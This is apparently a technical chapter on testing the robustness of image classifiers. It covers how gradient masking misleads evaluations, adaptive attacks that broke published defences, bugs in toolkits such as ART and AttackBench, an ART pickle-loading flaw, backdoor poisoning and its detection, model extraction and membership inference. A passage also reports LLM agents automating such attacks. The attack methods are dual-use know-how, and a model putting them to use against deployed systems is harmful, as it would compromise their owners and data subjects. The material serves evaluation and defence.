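Some functions have a gradient mathematically but lose it when the computer rounds numbers. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network so that its raw scores are far apart, which saturates the softmax and makes the gradient of the usual loss disappear. An attack can avoid this by using a loss based on the raw scores. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, did this on 100 test images and reduced a distilled network's accuracy from 95% to 1%. Similarly, the network had 99% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of AutoAttack's APGD and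 0% under the DLR version, which uses raw scores.

### Randomness and long computations

If a defence makes random choices, the gradient changes from one run to the next, and a step that works against one choice may fail against another. One defence for ImageNet resized each image to a random size and padded it with zeros in a random position. Its developers attacked a small, fixed set of these patterns, and the model still classified 32.8% of images correctly. They dismissed an attack on a much larger set as computationally impossible.

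Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem by sampling random patterns at each step and averaging the gradients. This method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attack reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted it as successful on an image only if the model misclassified that image all ten times.

Vanishing gradients occur in defences that clean an image through many rounds of computation before classifying it. Each round multiplies the gradient by some factor. If every round halves it, 30 rounds leave about a billionth of the original, and if every round doubles it, the gradient explodes. An attacker can avoid both problems by searching over a new variable *z* and building the image from it as *h*(*z*), with *h* chosen so that the cleaning step leaves every such image unchanged. The gradient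 then no longer has to pass through the cleaning rounds.

PixelDefend is a defence of this kind. It moves each image towards a nearby one that a generative model rates as more probable. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip this cleaning step when computing gradients, and reduced accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%. They had less success with Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one its generator can produce. They showed that adversarial examples exist among the generator's own images, but the cleaning step is imperfect and changes even those images. Their working attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

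### The defences of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples.

By 2020, defence papers normally included adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all thirteen defences they selected from recent conferences, although nearly all the developers had tried an adaptive attack themselves. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence but had not changed it to suit the new one.

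These are some of the results for CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budget is about 0.031, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
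| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |

Ensemble diversity, a defense with no masking built in, trains several networks to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes. Its developers tested it with attacks of only ten small steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Repeating the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards it, and a few repeats of this attack reduced accuracy to zero.

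The error-correcting codes defense combines many networks, each of which answers a different yes-or-no question about the image. Its implementation applied a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm to the outputs, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and changing the loss reduced accuracy under attack to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts, and keeping any successful adversarial input found along the way, reduced it to below 5%.

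The k-Winners-Take-All network keeps the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. AutoAttack had reduced the network's accuracy only to 18.50%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step of their attack.

None of the thirteen attacks needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues blamed the way developers tested their defences. They found that simple attacks aimed at the one or two parts of a defence that mattered usually worked better than the complicated attacks in the original papers.

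### Broken defences in ART

Nicolae and colleagues list nine defences against evasion in ART 1.0. Four of them are on the list of defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated:

- thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros on a ten-level scale;
- JPEG compression;
- total variance minimisation, which drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly;
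- PixelDefend.

A fifth, feature squeezing, reduces the number of levels a pixel can take, like the rounding in the example. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already presented successful adaptive attacks on it, and found that combining several weak defences added little protection. A sixth, training with random noise, gave almost no protection to the digit networks of Goodfellow and his colleagues. Adversarial training is the only one of the nine with a good record against adaptive attacks.

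The attacks on these defences were public before ART 1.0 came out, so a defence's presence in the library means only that ART's developers have written a usable version, not that the defence works against a white-box attacker. Including these defences is still useful, because researchers need old defences to test new attacks on and to compare new defences with. JPEG compression may also stop an attacker who doesn't know about it, though few threat models should depend on that.

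ART also contains much of what a tester needs to break these defences. If a defence is attached to the wrapper, ART can pass gradients through it or approximate them, which amounts to BPDA. ART also has a separate wrapper for EOT. However, the tester has to know when a defence makes these methods necessary. If the rounding is inside the network itself, PyTorch gives ART a gradient of zero.

### Adversarial training

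Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the average loss on the training images. The version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed reduces the average of the worst loss within the budget:

> minimise over θ the average of max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it by running PGD on each batch of images, then updates the parameters using the altered images and their correct labels.

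This method withstood later tests better because it changes the network's decisions and leaves the gradients usable. PGD still succeeds on about half the images, but Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below the 47% that the method's developers had reported. AutoAttack later measured 44.04%, a drop of three points, while other defences lost nearly all their accuracy.

The result of adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used. The thermometer encoding paper trained its network against a weak attack made for the encoding, and the network reached 30% robust accuracy, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The k-Winners-Take-All network did even worse, since adding that defence removed practically all the benefit of adversarial training.

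Training with seven steps of PGD takes about eight times as long as ordinary training, because each update needs eight passes forward and backward through the network instead of one. Faster methods exist, but they can produce less robust models. One of the two defenses that survived in 2018 trained mainly on single-step attacks and examples made in advance on another network. It had about 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, compared with over 70% for Madry's method.

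Clean accuracy also falls, by about eight points in Bunzel's comparison. The protection is limited to roughly the changes used in training, so a network trained only on ℓ∞ changes gains much less against changes measured by other norms.

### Warning signs

Several simple checks can reveal masking before anyone designs an adaptive attack.

Accuracy should fall to zero when the budget is large enough. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no model can do better than guessing. The network with error-correcting codes still had nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. Its developers had plotted accuracy against budget and concluded from the curve's steep fall that there was no masking, but they should have looked at where the curve ended. A curve that stays flat over a wide range of budgets is also suspicious.

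PGD, which takes many steps, should fool a model at least as often as FGSM, which takes only one, because PGD can take the same step and then correct its mistakes. If FGSM fools the model more often, PGD is getting stuck. The tester should also increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they tested the ensemble diversity defence. Athalye and colleagues argue that the threat model should not limit the number of steps, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust.

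A black-box attack should not reduce accuracy more than a white-box attack does. The developers' white-box attack left the adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding at 80% accuracy, but examples made on a different network reduced it to 67%, which was enough to show that the white-box attack was weak. Similarly, trying 100,000 random changes within the budget should not turn up an adversarial example that a gradient attack missed.

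If a model fails one of these checks, its score is almost certainly too high, unless the failure comes from a mistake in the setup. Passing every check is much weaker evidence that the score is accurate, because all the attacks in the test may have failed for the same reason, and their results would then agree even if the score were too high.

### Measuring how an attack failed

Pintor and colleagues turned this kind of detective work into six measurements, which a program can take before, during and after an attack.

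| Indicator | When it raises an alarm | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or produces an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | averaging, as in EOT |
| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later input that fails | keep the best result |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement | more or larger steps |
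| Transfer failure | the result fools the attacker's simplified model but not the real one | attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even without a budget | change the loss |

Silent success is a fault in the attack's code that affected PGD in both ART and Foolbox. Because of faults like this, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns against using library attacks without checking them.

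The indicators correctly flagged defences that other researchers had already broken. For a network protected by JPEG compression, the original developers had attacked the network without the compression and hoped that the results would transfer. This triggered the transfer indicator on 78% of the images. After Pintor and colleagues included the compression through BPDA and changed the attack's objective, accuracy fell from 74% to 1%. They also reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from 67% to 9%, but this attack still triggered two indicators. Those warnings were correct, because Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the same defence's accuracy to below 0.2% by using ten times as many noisy copies.

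Pintor and colleagues also tested six more recent robust models, five of them from RobustBench, and the last indicator flagged all six. They call these evaluations unreliable, but that claim is stronger than the evidence supports. An attack that doesn't limit the size of its changes can get stuck at changes far larger than 8/255 without having missed any adversarial example within that limit. Their suspicion is more reasonable for one model, which had 90% accuracy under attack and was flagged on all ten images checked.

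AutoAttack now also prints warnings for randomness, gradients of zero, and a Square Attack result that beats the gradient attacks. These warnings identify a problem but don't fix it, and the absence of warnings doesn't prove that a model is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which catch known bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### Can software design the attack?

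Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Adaptive AutoAttack, a program that tries many combinations of losses and settings, does somewhat better than AutoAttack but needs much more computation. It still can't detect a superfluous logarithm in a defence's code. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) recounts that the best way to break most image defences was for a person to write and run custom code.

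*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models, which can now write code, could take over that part. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of image defences from research papers, plus 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course. Each agent received the defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget. It had to get the defence running, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then extend that to PGD. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unmodified images.

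The best agent on research code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences running, made 22 differentiable and broke 11, so 29 of its 40 failures came before it had tried an attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because they kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. The agents also struggled with gradient masking itself. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up step that just added up the pixels, and when a gradient pointed the wrong way, it never found the right repair.

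Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher figures in the conference proceedings version of the paper, where a combination of agents broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the tidied-up ones. The benchmark's public list of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so 37% is probably too low for current agents. *Claudini* (2026), which used agents to improve attacks on language models, proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any defence.

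A standard run of ART or Foolbox doesn't include such a search. It uses the loss that comes with the attack and the gradient that the framework returns. It also counts an attack as successful whenever the predicted class changes, which is wrong for a defence that can reject an input as suspicious.

One of the thirteen defences from 2020 added noise to each image and checked how much the raw scores moved. It could recognise PGD attacks, because they make the model unusually confident in the wrong class, and Carlini-Wagner attacks, because they stop so close to the decision boundary that a little noise undoes them. The defence's developers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning sign in the published results. They then designed an attack that copied the raw scores of an ordinary image from another class, averaged over the noise.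 This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

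## Faults and upkeep of the toolkits

The testing software can also make a robustness score too high. If a library's version of an attack contains an error or stops too early, it finds fewer adversarial examples, and the model looks more robust than it is, even if its gradients are usable.

DEEPSEC, the benchmark that averaged its results over attacks, is an early example. It combined 16 attacks with 13 defences and appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, praised the aim but called the results "fundamentally flawed and misleading". DEEPSEC's developers had made their adversarial examples on undefended models and then tried them on the defended ones, which amounts to a transfer attack with a badly chosen substitute model. They also made statistical mistakes and did not report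 how much their results varied.

DEEPSEC's code also contained errors that, according to Carlini, made both the attacks and the defences look much less effective than they were. A faulty attack raises a model's score and a faulty defence lowers it, so nobody can correct the published figures without rerunning the tests. Owotogbe and colleagues found five commits (recorded changes to the code) in DEEPSEC's repository, all from 2019. GitHub users gave it 18 stars in 2025, so people were evidently still finding it.

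### How AttackBench compares attack code

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested attack code much more systematically. It ran about 20 gradient-based attacks against nine image classifiers, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. It tested the versions of each attack in ART, Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and AdvLib, along with the original authors' code where it was available. This came to 102 implementations, counting each norm separately.

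AttackBench limited each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions (forward passes) and gradient calculations (backward passes). An attack that needs one of each per step therefore got 1,000 steps. AttackBench counts the passes with its own wrapper around the model. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns only the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish running but finds nothing more. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example found, even if the attack's own code would have returned a worse one.

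AttackBench looks for the smallest change that fools the model. For attacks with a fixed budget, such as PGD, it halves the budget after a success or doubles it after a failure until it has both a success and a failure, then narrows the gap between those two budgets. It makes ten tries in all. It leaves nearly all other settings at the library's defaults.

The resulting score, called optimality, compares an attack's curve of accuracy against budget with the curve for the best result that any attack found on each image. The ten images and two attacks from the discussion of robustness scores show how it works. Clean accuracy was 80%, and the combined curve reached zero at a budget of 20, so a model that withstood everything up to that budget would have an area of 80% × 20, or 16, under its curve. The actual areas are 8.1 for attack A, 7.8 for attack B and 7.1 for the better attack on each image:

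> optimality of A = (16 − 8.1) / (16 − 7.1) = 89%
>
> optimality of B = (16 − 7.8) / (16 − 7.1) = 92%

An attack that never succeeded would score 0%. The final score is the average over all models for the same dataset.

A high optimality score in AttackBench means only that no other attack in the test did much better. AdvLib's APGD scored 95.8% under ℓ∞ on one of the nine models, a k-Winners-Take-All network. Tramèr and colleagues needed 20,000 noisy copies of the image at every step to break that defence. AttackBench allows only 2,000 passes, so all its attacks were probably far from optimal on this model.

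The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but its subtotals of 510 for CIFAR-10 (102 implementations on five models) and 140 for ImageNet (35 on four) add up to 650. The missing 165 equals the 33 ℓ∞ implementations times the five CIFAR-10 models, and the appendix has results from a separate run of ℓ∞ attacks on one image at a time. That run probably explains the difference, though the paper doesn't say so.

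AdvLib, Foolbox and the original authors' code supplied most of the top results in AttackBench. ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust appeared among them much less consistently. Two members of the AttackBench team also develop AdvLib, and team members had designed the attacks that came first under ℓ0 and ℓ2. The code is public, so others can check the ranking.

### APGD in ART

The clearest case is APGD, the version of PGD that sets its own step size. These are its optimality scores on CIFAR-10:

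| Version | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 90.9% | 92.9% | 97.5% |
| ART | 25.6% | 71.5% | 77.5% |

Under ℓ1, ART's version fooled the models on 98.8% of images, but it needed much larger changes. Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and found that ART starts the attack from five random points by default, where the original uses one. With 2,000 passes split over ten tries, each try is allotted about 200. If a try runs all five starts in full, it uses 1,000, and the limit stops the search after two tries. Under ℓ1 the search begins at a budget of 10, so it might test budgets of 10 and 5 and never reach smaller ones.

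This explanation is probably incomplete. The same five starts cost ART only 20 or 21 points under the other two norms, against 65 under ℓ1. ART's APGD also used about 1,180 passes per image on average under ℓ1, so at least two-fifths of its searches must have ended before the limit. A likely further cause is that the 90.9% belongs to APGD-ℓ1, a variant designed specially for that norm, and the 25.6% to general APGD. (In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues credit the 90.9% to AdvLib, but the detailed tables put it under the original code.)

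The default of five starts is reasonable for many users. Someone who tests a model at a single budget of 8/255, with no limit on passes, gets a stronger attack from five starts than from one. The default causes problems when the tester has a fixed amount of computation and doesn't notice how the attack uses it. In ART, `nb_random_init` sets the number of starts.

An attack's original code sometimes performs worse than a library's version. On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% under ℓ2 and 97% under ℓ∞, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to the default loss, which is cross-entropy in the original and DLR in AdvLib. But the original code did very well with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, so the choice of loss must matter far more for some models than for others. AutoAttack avoids the problem by running APGD with both losses.

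No library is best in every case, either. For plain PGD under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the five-model average is 82% for ART, 80% for Foolbox and only 55% for AdvLib.

Some implementations are correct but wasteful. ART's Carlini-Wagner attack under ℓ2 makes about three backward passes for every forward pass, while the CleverHans version makes one, so ART's version completes fewer steps within the same limit. Catal and Günther (2024), in *AdvSecureNet*, timed 20 steps of PGD on the CIFAR-10 training images. ART took 11.0 minutes, and the five other toolkits took between 3.1 and 3.9. Catal and Günther were promoting their own toolkit, but they also found that ART was the fastest of three at adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card. Their own toolkit was faster on ImageNet. A slow attack is a risk mainly because testers may use fewer steps or images to save time.

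### Crashes and silent failures

Coding errors are a different matter from defaults, because no choice of settings makes them reasonable. Cinà and colleagues say they found five and describe three:

- Foolbox's version of the Fast Minimum-Norm attack for ℓ0 crashes while it is limiting the size of the change, because it looks for an entry beyond the end of an array.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks crashes in a similar way on a batch of images if one of the labels equals the number of classes.
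- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from misclassified inputs, crashes if it fails to find such an input for every image.

Crashes waste time but don't produce a false score, since the tester sees that the attack failed. A much worse failure appears only in the paper's detailed tables. When Torchattacks' APGD ran on batches of images, it made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended CIFAR-10 network was 5.2%, exactly the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The network's robust accuracy is zero, but a tester who relied on this run would report 94.8%.

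The same attack worked and tied for first place when it received one image at a time. The fault may be in Torchattacks or in how AttackBench passes it a batch, and it may be one of the two errors that the paper counts but does not describe.

It also raises doubt about the scores. By the formula, an attack that does nothing should score close to zero, but in the tables this one scores between 56% and 71% under ℓ2, higher than some attacks that fooled the model on nearly every image. Scores near 100% are still informative, but ART's 25.6% shouldn't be taken to mean that its attack is about a quarter as good as the best one.

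Whether the libraries have fixed these faults depends largely on whether anyone still maintains them. Owotogbe and colleagues date the last commit on Torchattacks' main branch to 2023, before AttackBench came out, so as of January 2026 that branch could not contain a correction. Foolbox's last commit was in 2024, which left little time for one. ART has had several releases since, so its default number of restarts may no longer be five and is worth checking.

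### Which projects are still active

Owotogbe and colleagues studied 28 toolkits, using a method adapted from earlier work on fairness toolkits. They counted a toolkit as active if the main branch of its code had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five were active: ART, SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware, LLMart and ASTRA-RL. Another 22, including Foolbox, CleverHans, AutoAttack and TextAttack, were inactive, and the owners of PromptBench had archived its repository, making it read-only.

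The paper estimates that half of such projects become inactive within 40.63 months of the first commit, or about three years and five months. The final lifespans of the five active projects are unknown, so the estimate counts each as active up to the day of the survey. About 92% of projects are still active after one year and 30% after five. Elsewhere the paper gives a median of 34.7 months. The two figures differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the shorter one probably runs to the last commit and the longer one to the date when the project counts as inactive under the rule.

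Popularity says little about upkeep. CleverHans has more stars than any other toolkit in the study, over 6,400, and is inactive.

But an inactive toolkit may still work well. The FGSM calculation hasn't changed since 2014, and code that implements it correctly doesn't need improving. Leaving AutoAttack unchanged is an advantage, because any change to its attacks would make new scores harder to compare with those already on RobustBench. The 180-day rule also misses work outside the main branch, and an inactive project can resume at any time.

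When a toolkit is inactive, a new version of PyTorch may break its old attacks, and nobody adds new ones. If a user finds an error, there may be nobody to correct it. The inactive projects had a median of zero code contributors over the previous two years.

Active projects can still be slow to fix faults. ART's developers have closed 903 reported issues, taking an average of 173 days for each, longer than any of the other four active projects. An active project can also have poor attacks, as ART's results in AttackBench show.

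### A security flaw in ART

Toolkits can also put the tester's computer at risk. In May 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry on a flaw in every version of ART up to 1.20.1. The flaw affects the component for Kubeflow, which runs machine learning jobs on a cluster of computers.

The flaw comes from pickle, the Python format in which PyTorch traditionally saves models. A pickle file can store instructions as well as numbers, and Python carries out those instructions when it opens the file. PyTorch's loading command has a setting, `weights_only=True`, that restricts what a file may contain, but ART's Kubeflow component doesn't use it. An attacker who can put a file in the storage the job reads from, or point the job to a different file, can therefore run any program on the machine that does the testing.

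Tenable's *CVE-2026-31229* rated the flaw critical, but NVD had not scored it. OpenCVE's *CVE 2026 31229* (2026) listed no fix or workaround from the developers and no confirmed attacks. Its automatically generated advice was to upgrade to a release that loads files safely, but no such release existed in June 2026, when 1.20.1 was still the latest version of ART.

Until a fix appears, users can add the missing setting and restrict who may write to the storage. PyTorch has used the safe setting by default since version 2.6, so jobs that run on that version or later should be protected. Someone who wraps their own network in Python, as in the earlier examples, doesn't use the Kubeflow component. But robustness testers often load models that other people have trained, and the same caution applies to any model file from a stranger.

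### What to record and cross-check

The statement "We tested the model with ART" doesn't give enough information to repeat a test or to find out later whether a known fault affected it. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact release or commit, the date, the versions of the framework and other packages, the full configuration and any known limitations. They also suggest noting whether the project was active and what rule was used to decide this. Keeping a copy of the whole software environment makes it possible to run the test again after the project becomes inactive.

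The configuration should include the loss, the number of steps and restarts, the batch size, and any limit on computation, even where the tester left them at their defaults, because these settings caused trouble in AttackBench. Counting the forward and backward passes also helps. The failed APGD run made one forward pass and no backward passes, so a count would have exposed the failure immediately.

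A good first check of an attack is to run it on an undefended network trained on the same data. At the usual perturbation budgets, a working white-box attack should bring that network's accuracy close to zero. If it can't, its result on a defended network is not evidence of robustness.

The tester can then run the same attack from a second library, with the budget, loss, steps and restarts set to match. Any large difference in the results needs explaining, though the cause may be just a different default setting. Until then, the tester can combine the results by counting an image as broken if either library broke it. This is safe as long as the tester reruns the original model on each altered image and measures its distance from the unaltered image.

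Close agreement between two libraries is reassuring, but they can share a fault, as ART and Foolbox did with silent success in PGD.

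## Tests for poisoning, model theft and data leakage

The tests described so far all use evasion attacks, which are the only kind in Foolbox and make up 89.1% of the attacks counted by Owotogbe and colleagues. ART also covers poisoning, extraction and inference attacks. Robust accuracy doesn't measure resistance to these three, so a model can rank first on a robustness leaderboard and still be easy to poison or copy, or leak its training data.

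### A backdoor test

A poisoning test requires the training data and enough computing time to retrain the model. To simulate an attack, the tester chooses a trigger, adds it to a small share of the training images, relabels those images as a target class and trains the model on the result. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* gives the example of a traffic-sign network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the sign has a yellow sticky note on it. Once the backdoor is in place, the attacker can cause this error by attaching a note, without using gradients or querying the model.

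The tester then measures clean accuracy and the trigger's success rate. The success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, ran this test on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a solid 3 × 3 square near the bottom-right corner, at maximum brightness. The figures are averages over five training runs of a small network:

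| Share of training images poisoned | Clean accuracy | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.9% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 76.8% | 91.7% |
| 5% | 76.2% | 96.5% |
| 10% | 76.2% | 97.2% |

Poisoning 500 of the 50,000 images was enough to install the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points, about as much as it varied between runs, so a buyer who tested the network only on ordinary images would not notice the backdoor. On a set of small chest X-rays, however, poisoning 10% of the images lowered average clean accuracy from 86.6% to 75.6%, with large differences between runs.

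The 0% row is a control. An unpoisoned network puts 3.9% of the marked images in the target class by ordinary error, so those can't be attributed to the trigger. For the same reason, the count must exclude images that already belong to the target class. Including them would raise the control figure to about 11%.

The success rate applies only to the trigger the tester planted. It shows how easily a backdoor can be planted through this training process, but can't show whether someone else has already planted one, because the tester doesn't know which trigger to try.

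### Activation clustering

Detectors are used to find unknown backdoors. ART's first full release, version 1.0.0, had no poisoning attacks but included a detection method called activation clustering, which IBM had first shipped in version 0.3.0. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) introduced the idea behind it, which is that a network can give a poisoned image and a genuine one the same label for different reasons. The network labels a real aeroplane as an aeroplane because of its wings, but it gives a poisoned frog the same label because the image has the features of a frog plus a white square. That difference should be visible in the network's activations.

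The method works as follows:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training image through the network and record the outputs of the last hidden layer, known as activations.
3. Group these records by class.
4. Compress each record to a few numbers. Nicolae and colleagues use independent component analysis, which worked better for them than the more common principal component analysis.
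5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and assigns every record to the nearer one.
6. Decide which clusters, if any, contain poison.

The last step is the hard one, because k-means returns two clusters even when the data contains no poison. ART compares the clusters' sizes, the distance between them and how close together the points in each one are. It can also display each cluster's images for a person to inspect. In one demonstration on handwritten digits, a cluster from the class "five" consisted of fours with a small dot in the corner.

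Tamang counted the smaller cluster as poison only if it made up at most 35% of its class. On CIFAR-10, this rule caught 91.6% of the poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 1% and 96.0% at 5%. It caught none at 10%, the rate at which the backdoor worked best.

Tamang traces the failure to the size rule, and the arithmetic supports this. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images. Adding 500 poisoned images to the target class makes them 9% of it, and adding 2,500 makes them 33%, just under the 35% limit. Adding 5,000 makes them half the class, which is over the limit, and the detector flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. Raising the limit to 50% wouldn't help, because the detector would then flag the smaller cluster of every clean class too. Even at 35%, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images in two of the five runs without poison.

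Tamang compressed the activations with principal component analysis, so ART's own version might give somewhat different figures. But any rule that relies on poison being a minority of its class will fail when it isn't.

Detection also depends on the trigger, so a detector tested only on white squares has been tested on an easy case. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) notes that activation clustering often relies on an explicit trigger that leaves a distinct pattern of activations. In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025), which generates triggers for sensor readings, clean and poisoned samples did not form separate clusters.

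### Model extraction

For an extraction test, the tester supplies the original model, an untrained model to become the copy, and inputs, which don't need labels. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.extraction* module includes three attacks. Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets, both from 2018, send the inputs to the original model and train the copy on its outputs. Knockoff Nets can also adapt its choice of inputs during the attack. The third attack, from 2019, reconstructs a network's weights, but only works on networks with two layers of a simple type.

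The documentation gives a default of one query for both training attacks, so a tester who doesn't raise it gets a worthless copy and may conclude that the model is hard to steal.

The linear model from the earlier examples, *f*(*x*) = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5*x*₃ − 0.2, shows how much the form of the answers matters. If a service returns raw scores, four queries are enough:

| Query | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
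| (0, 0, 0) | −0.2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.8 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 1 |

Subtracting the first score from the others gives the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, which allow an exact copy of the model. The 2019 attack extends this to networks with units that switch on and off by searching for the points where the slope changes. In the bent model, the slope for *x*₂ jumps from −1 to 3 at 0.55, which reveals the extra unit's threshold and its weight of 4.

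If the service returns only classes, an attacker learns much less from the same queries. The model *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 0.6 gives the same classes as the original for all four queries, but it puts the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) in class 0, where the original puts it in class 1. The tester therefore has to judge the copy on inputs that the attacker didn't send.

A copied model can be scored on accuracy or on agreement with the original, and the two scores can differ a lot. Accuracy is the share of test inputs the copy gets right. Agreement, also called fidelity, is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Suppose the original is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs and the copy on 880. The two models agree on 98% of inputs if the copy repeats all the original's mistakes and adds 20 of its own, but on only 78% if they never err on the same input.

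A thief who wants to stop paying for a service cares about the copy's accuracy, while an attacker who wants a substitute model for building adversarial examples cares about how often it agrees with the original. Even agreement on ordinary test inputs may overstate how useful the copy is to the second attacker, since adversarial examples depend on how the models behave near the boundary between classes. pepr's *ART Extraction Attacks*, which describes a wrapper around ART's attacks, lists the copy's accuracy overall and for each class, but not its agreement with the original. The wrapper keeps the copies, so a tester can calculate agreement.

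A stolen copy's accuracy and its agreement with the original model both need a baseline for comparison. If a copy is 88% accurate but the thief could have reached 87% by training on public labelled data, stealing the model gained little. Agreement is easily high when one class dominates. If a bank's model approves 95% of applications, a model that approves every application agrees with it 95% of the time.

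### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the data had the same disease. The tester needs some records that were in the training data and some that weren't, all from the same kind of source. If the two groups come from different hospitals, the attack may only learn to tell the hospitals apart. Once the model's predictions have been collected, the attack can run without the model. An ART notebook, *classifier blackbox lookup table*, does this using a stored table of predictions.

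Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.inference.membership_inference* module contains several attacks that infer whether a record was in a model's training set. The simplest labels a record a member of the training set if the model classifies it correctly. For a network that is right on 99.9% of its training images and 93.6% of new ones, this rule correctly labels nearly every member but also labels 93.6% of non-members as members. Another attack uses HopSkipJump to measure how far a record lies from the decision boundary and treats distant records as members. A third trains a second model to distinguish members from non-members using the first model's outputs.

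An attacker who doesn't know any members of the target's training set can build shadow models, which are imitations of the target trained on similar data. The attacker knows which records went into the shadow models, so they can use these models to practise telling members from non-members.

Membership inference attacks are traditionally measured by balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses about whether a record was in the training data, when half the records were. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use two hypothetical attacks to show that the same score can reflect very different privacy risks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%. Used on 100,000 patients, the first would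 expose 100 of them with certainty, while the second would tell the attacker almost nothing about anyone.

Carlini and colleagues therefore report the true positive rate, the share of members that the attack identifies, at a fixed low false positive rate, the share of non-members that it wrongly accuses. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
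|---|---|---|
| Low loss means member | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Early shadow-model attack | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Attack that guesses only on outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

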